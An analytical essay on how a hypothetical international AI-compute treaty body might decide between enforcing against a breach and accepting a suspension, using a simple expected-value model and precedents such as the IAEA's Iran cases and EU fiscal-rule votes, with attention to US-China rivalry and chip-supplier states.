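Suppose that stopping a breach is worth 100 points to a treaty body, and that enforcement would leave the body and the accused each 20 points worse off. A deal avoids this combined loss of 40 points. If the chance of successful enforcement falls from 0.6 to 0.5 during a pause, the accused gains 10 points of bargaining strength, and a deal can still hold. If the chance falls to 0.1 instead, the accused gains 50 points, which is more than the loss the deal avoids, so it will have both the power and the motive to reopen the terms.

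Iran's conversion plant and North Korea's enrichment programme each shifted the balance in this way. The American withdrawal from the 2015 deal with Iran showed that the problem can also arise on the other side.

### A rule for choosing between enforcement and suspension

With the same numbers, stopping the breach is worth 100 and enforcement costs 20. Enforcing now has a 0.6 chance of success, so its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40.

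If the body accepts a suspension, there is a chance of 0.3 that it leads to a settlement that stops the breach. Otherwise the body can enforce later, when success has a chance of *q*. That is worth 100*q* − 20, or zero if the body gives up because the attempt would not be worth the cost. The value of waiting is therefore:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (the larger of 100*q* − 20 and 0)

If the chance *q* that later enforcement would succeed is 0.5, waiting is worth 30 + 0.7 × 30 = 51, so the body should accept the suspension. If *q* is 0.1, later enforcement would lose 10 points on average, so the body would not attempt it. Waiting is then worth only 30, and the body should enforce now. Enforcing now and accepting the suspension are worth the same when *q* is about 0.34.

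The break-even point moves with the chance of a settlement.

| Chance of a settlement | Waiting is better if later enforcement succeeds with a chance above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 |

At 0.4, waiting is never worse than enforcing, even if the body would later give up.

The rule can also set a time limit. If the chance of success starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.03 a month because the accused keeps adding chips or improving its methods, it drops below 0.34 in the ninth month, so the suspension should end within eight months unless a settlement is close.

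Better terms can slow the fall in the later chance. Keeping it at 0.5 instead of 0.1 raises the value of waiting by 21 points, slightly more than the cost of enforcement. If negotiators can't get both, they should usually prefer a freeze on new chips to a friendlier promise.

The calculation treats the body as one decision-maker, but each member votes according to what it stands to lose. When the later chance is 0.1, the body gets 40 points from enforcing now and 30 from waiting. A member that would also lose 15 points of trade with the accused gets only 25 from enforcing, so it votes to wait. Any private loss above 10 points has the same effect. The member may be quite sure of the breach and still vote for the outcome that is worse for the body, as Italy apparently did in 2003.

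### What the rule leaves out

The calculation's biggest omission is that the chance of a settlement depends on what the accused decides, so it isn't fixed at 0.3. If the accused expects the body to give up later, it has little reason to settle, and the chance might fall to 0.1. Waiting would then be worth 10. A credible threat would raise the chance.

The rule also assumes that the breach is real. If there is only an even chance that it is, and inspectors would find out during the suspension, enforcing now is worth 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10. Waiting is worth 15, even if later enforcement would be hopeless, because the body would avoid the losses from punishing an innocent member. Doubt about the facts is therefore a good reason for a suspension only if the suspension lets inspectors in.

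A failed attempt may do harm beyond the wasted effort. The 2025 strikes on Iran, for example, ended inspections of the bombed sites. An attack could also start a war, which would be far worse than a lost contract.

Other members will also draw conclusions from the case. If accepting a suspension raises the probability of one further breach by 0.2, and that breach would do 100 points of harm, the value of waiting falls by 20 points. At a later chance of 0.5, it falls from 51 to 31, making enforcement now the better choice. However, a verified pause has some value even if it fails, because the forbidden activity stops for some months.

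Nobody can measure these chances for a real case, and governors would argue over each of them. The rule still helps show which argument matters. In the example, a fall in the later chance from 0.5 to 0.1 reverses the decision even if everyone agrees on how likely a settlement is, yet diplomats tend to debate whether the accused is sincere.

### The United States and China as judges and accused

If the United States and China led a compute body, they would have the most say in judging breaches and would also be the members most able to commit a serious one. MIRI's draft requires both countries to agree before the council acts, so either could block a case against itself. The EU at least barred an accused country from voting on its own case.

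France and Germany were allies who protected each other, whereas the United States and China are rivals who would each gain if the body found the other in breach. This rivalry could make them better at watching for breaches, but it would also tempt them to exaggerate. Their intelligence agencies could present a suspicion as a fact.

Rivals may also protect each other if both have something to hide. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each keep a few thousand undeclared chips and suspect the other of doing the same. If either accused the other, it would invite an accusation in return, and a successful demand for access to a Chinese military site would set a precedent for demanding access to an American one. Both might therefore prefer to stay silent, and the body's records would then suggest that both were complying while their secret programmes advanced.

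In a council of two, barring the accused from voting would leave the accuser as the only judge, and neither government would accept a verdict from the other alone. The body would need more voting members, and the 2003 vote suggests that it should also bar any member with an open case against it. If both powers were under suspicion, smaller states would judge both.

Those states could establish facts, but they could hardly enforce a decision. Suppose enforcement against a superpower costs 60 points instead of 20, because it might retaliate or go to war. Even with a 0.6 chance of success, enforcing now is worth nothing, while a suspension with a 0.3 chance of settlement is worth at least 30. Against a small state that imports all its chips, enforcement might cost 10 and have a 0.8 chance of success. Enforcing now would then be worth 70, and waiting would be better only if the chance of enforcing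 successfully later stayed above about 0.67.

A body that followed the rule would therefore bargain with large members and punish small ones for the same breach, and small members would notice the difference. In 2003 the Netherlands, Austria and Finland, together with Spain, voted against sparing France and Germany, and ministers from some of the smaller countries admitted afterwards that they might have set a dangerous precedent, RFE/RL reported. Cancelling Portugal's fine in 2016 was fair in that it treated a small country as leniently as the large ones, but equal leniency does not stop members from breaking the rules.

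Reversed voting could help with the United States and China only if both accepted it before either was accused. They might accept it for limited steps such as sending inspectors or recording a breach, since neither punishes anyone. They are much less likely to accept an automatic penalty against themselves. Someone would also still have to start the process, and if that were the body's director-general, both governments would try to appoint a cautious one.

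### States that make chips and states that need them

The most practical penalty in a compute agreement is to cut off a violator's chip supply. Only a few places could do this, chiefly Taiwan (home of TSMC), the Netherlands (home of the lithography company ASML), and South Korea (home of two of the three main suppliers of AI memory).

These suppliers would bear much of the cost of a ban on sales to China because their companies would lose customers, while a country with no chip industry could vote for the ban at no expense. Under the decision rule, a private loss of more than 10 points was enough to change a vote. Members could share the loss through a compensation fund, as the ozone treaty's members shared the cost of closing Russia's factories. They could also write the ban into the agreement, so that a supplier would not have to choose between its treaty obligations and its customer each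 time.

Supplier countries also have influence beyond their votes, because a ban works only if they stop issuing export licences. If the board outvoted the Netherlands and South Korea, shipments might continue despite the resolution. Giving Taiwan a seat would also be difficult, because China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would object.

If the accused were the United States, however, suppliers could hardly cut it off, because it could retaliate in kind. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and both ASML and TSMC depend on American technology.

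States that buy computing power would have similar worries. A government whose hospitals and banks run on American or Chinese cloud services would hesitate to vote against the country that provides those services. It could abstain rather than openly defend the accused.

The voting rule determines whether an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The IAEA Board's 2005 finding against Iran needed only a simple majority, and it passed with 22 votes in favor, 12 abstentions and only Venezuela opposed. If it had needed two thirds of all 35 members, as the EU's rule required two thirds of all weighted votes, it would have fallen two votes short. In a compute body where many members depend on a supplier, many would probably abstain, and a rule that counts abstentions as votes against would let them protect the supplier without openly opposing a finding.
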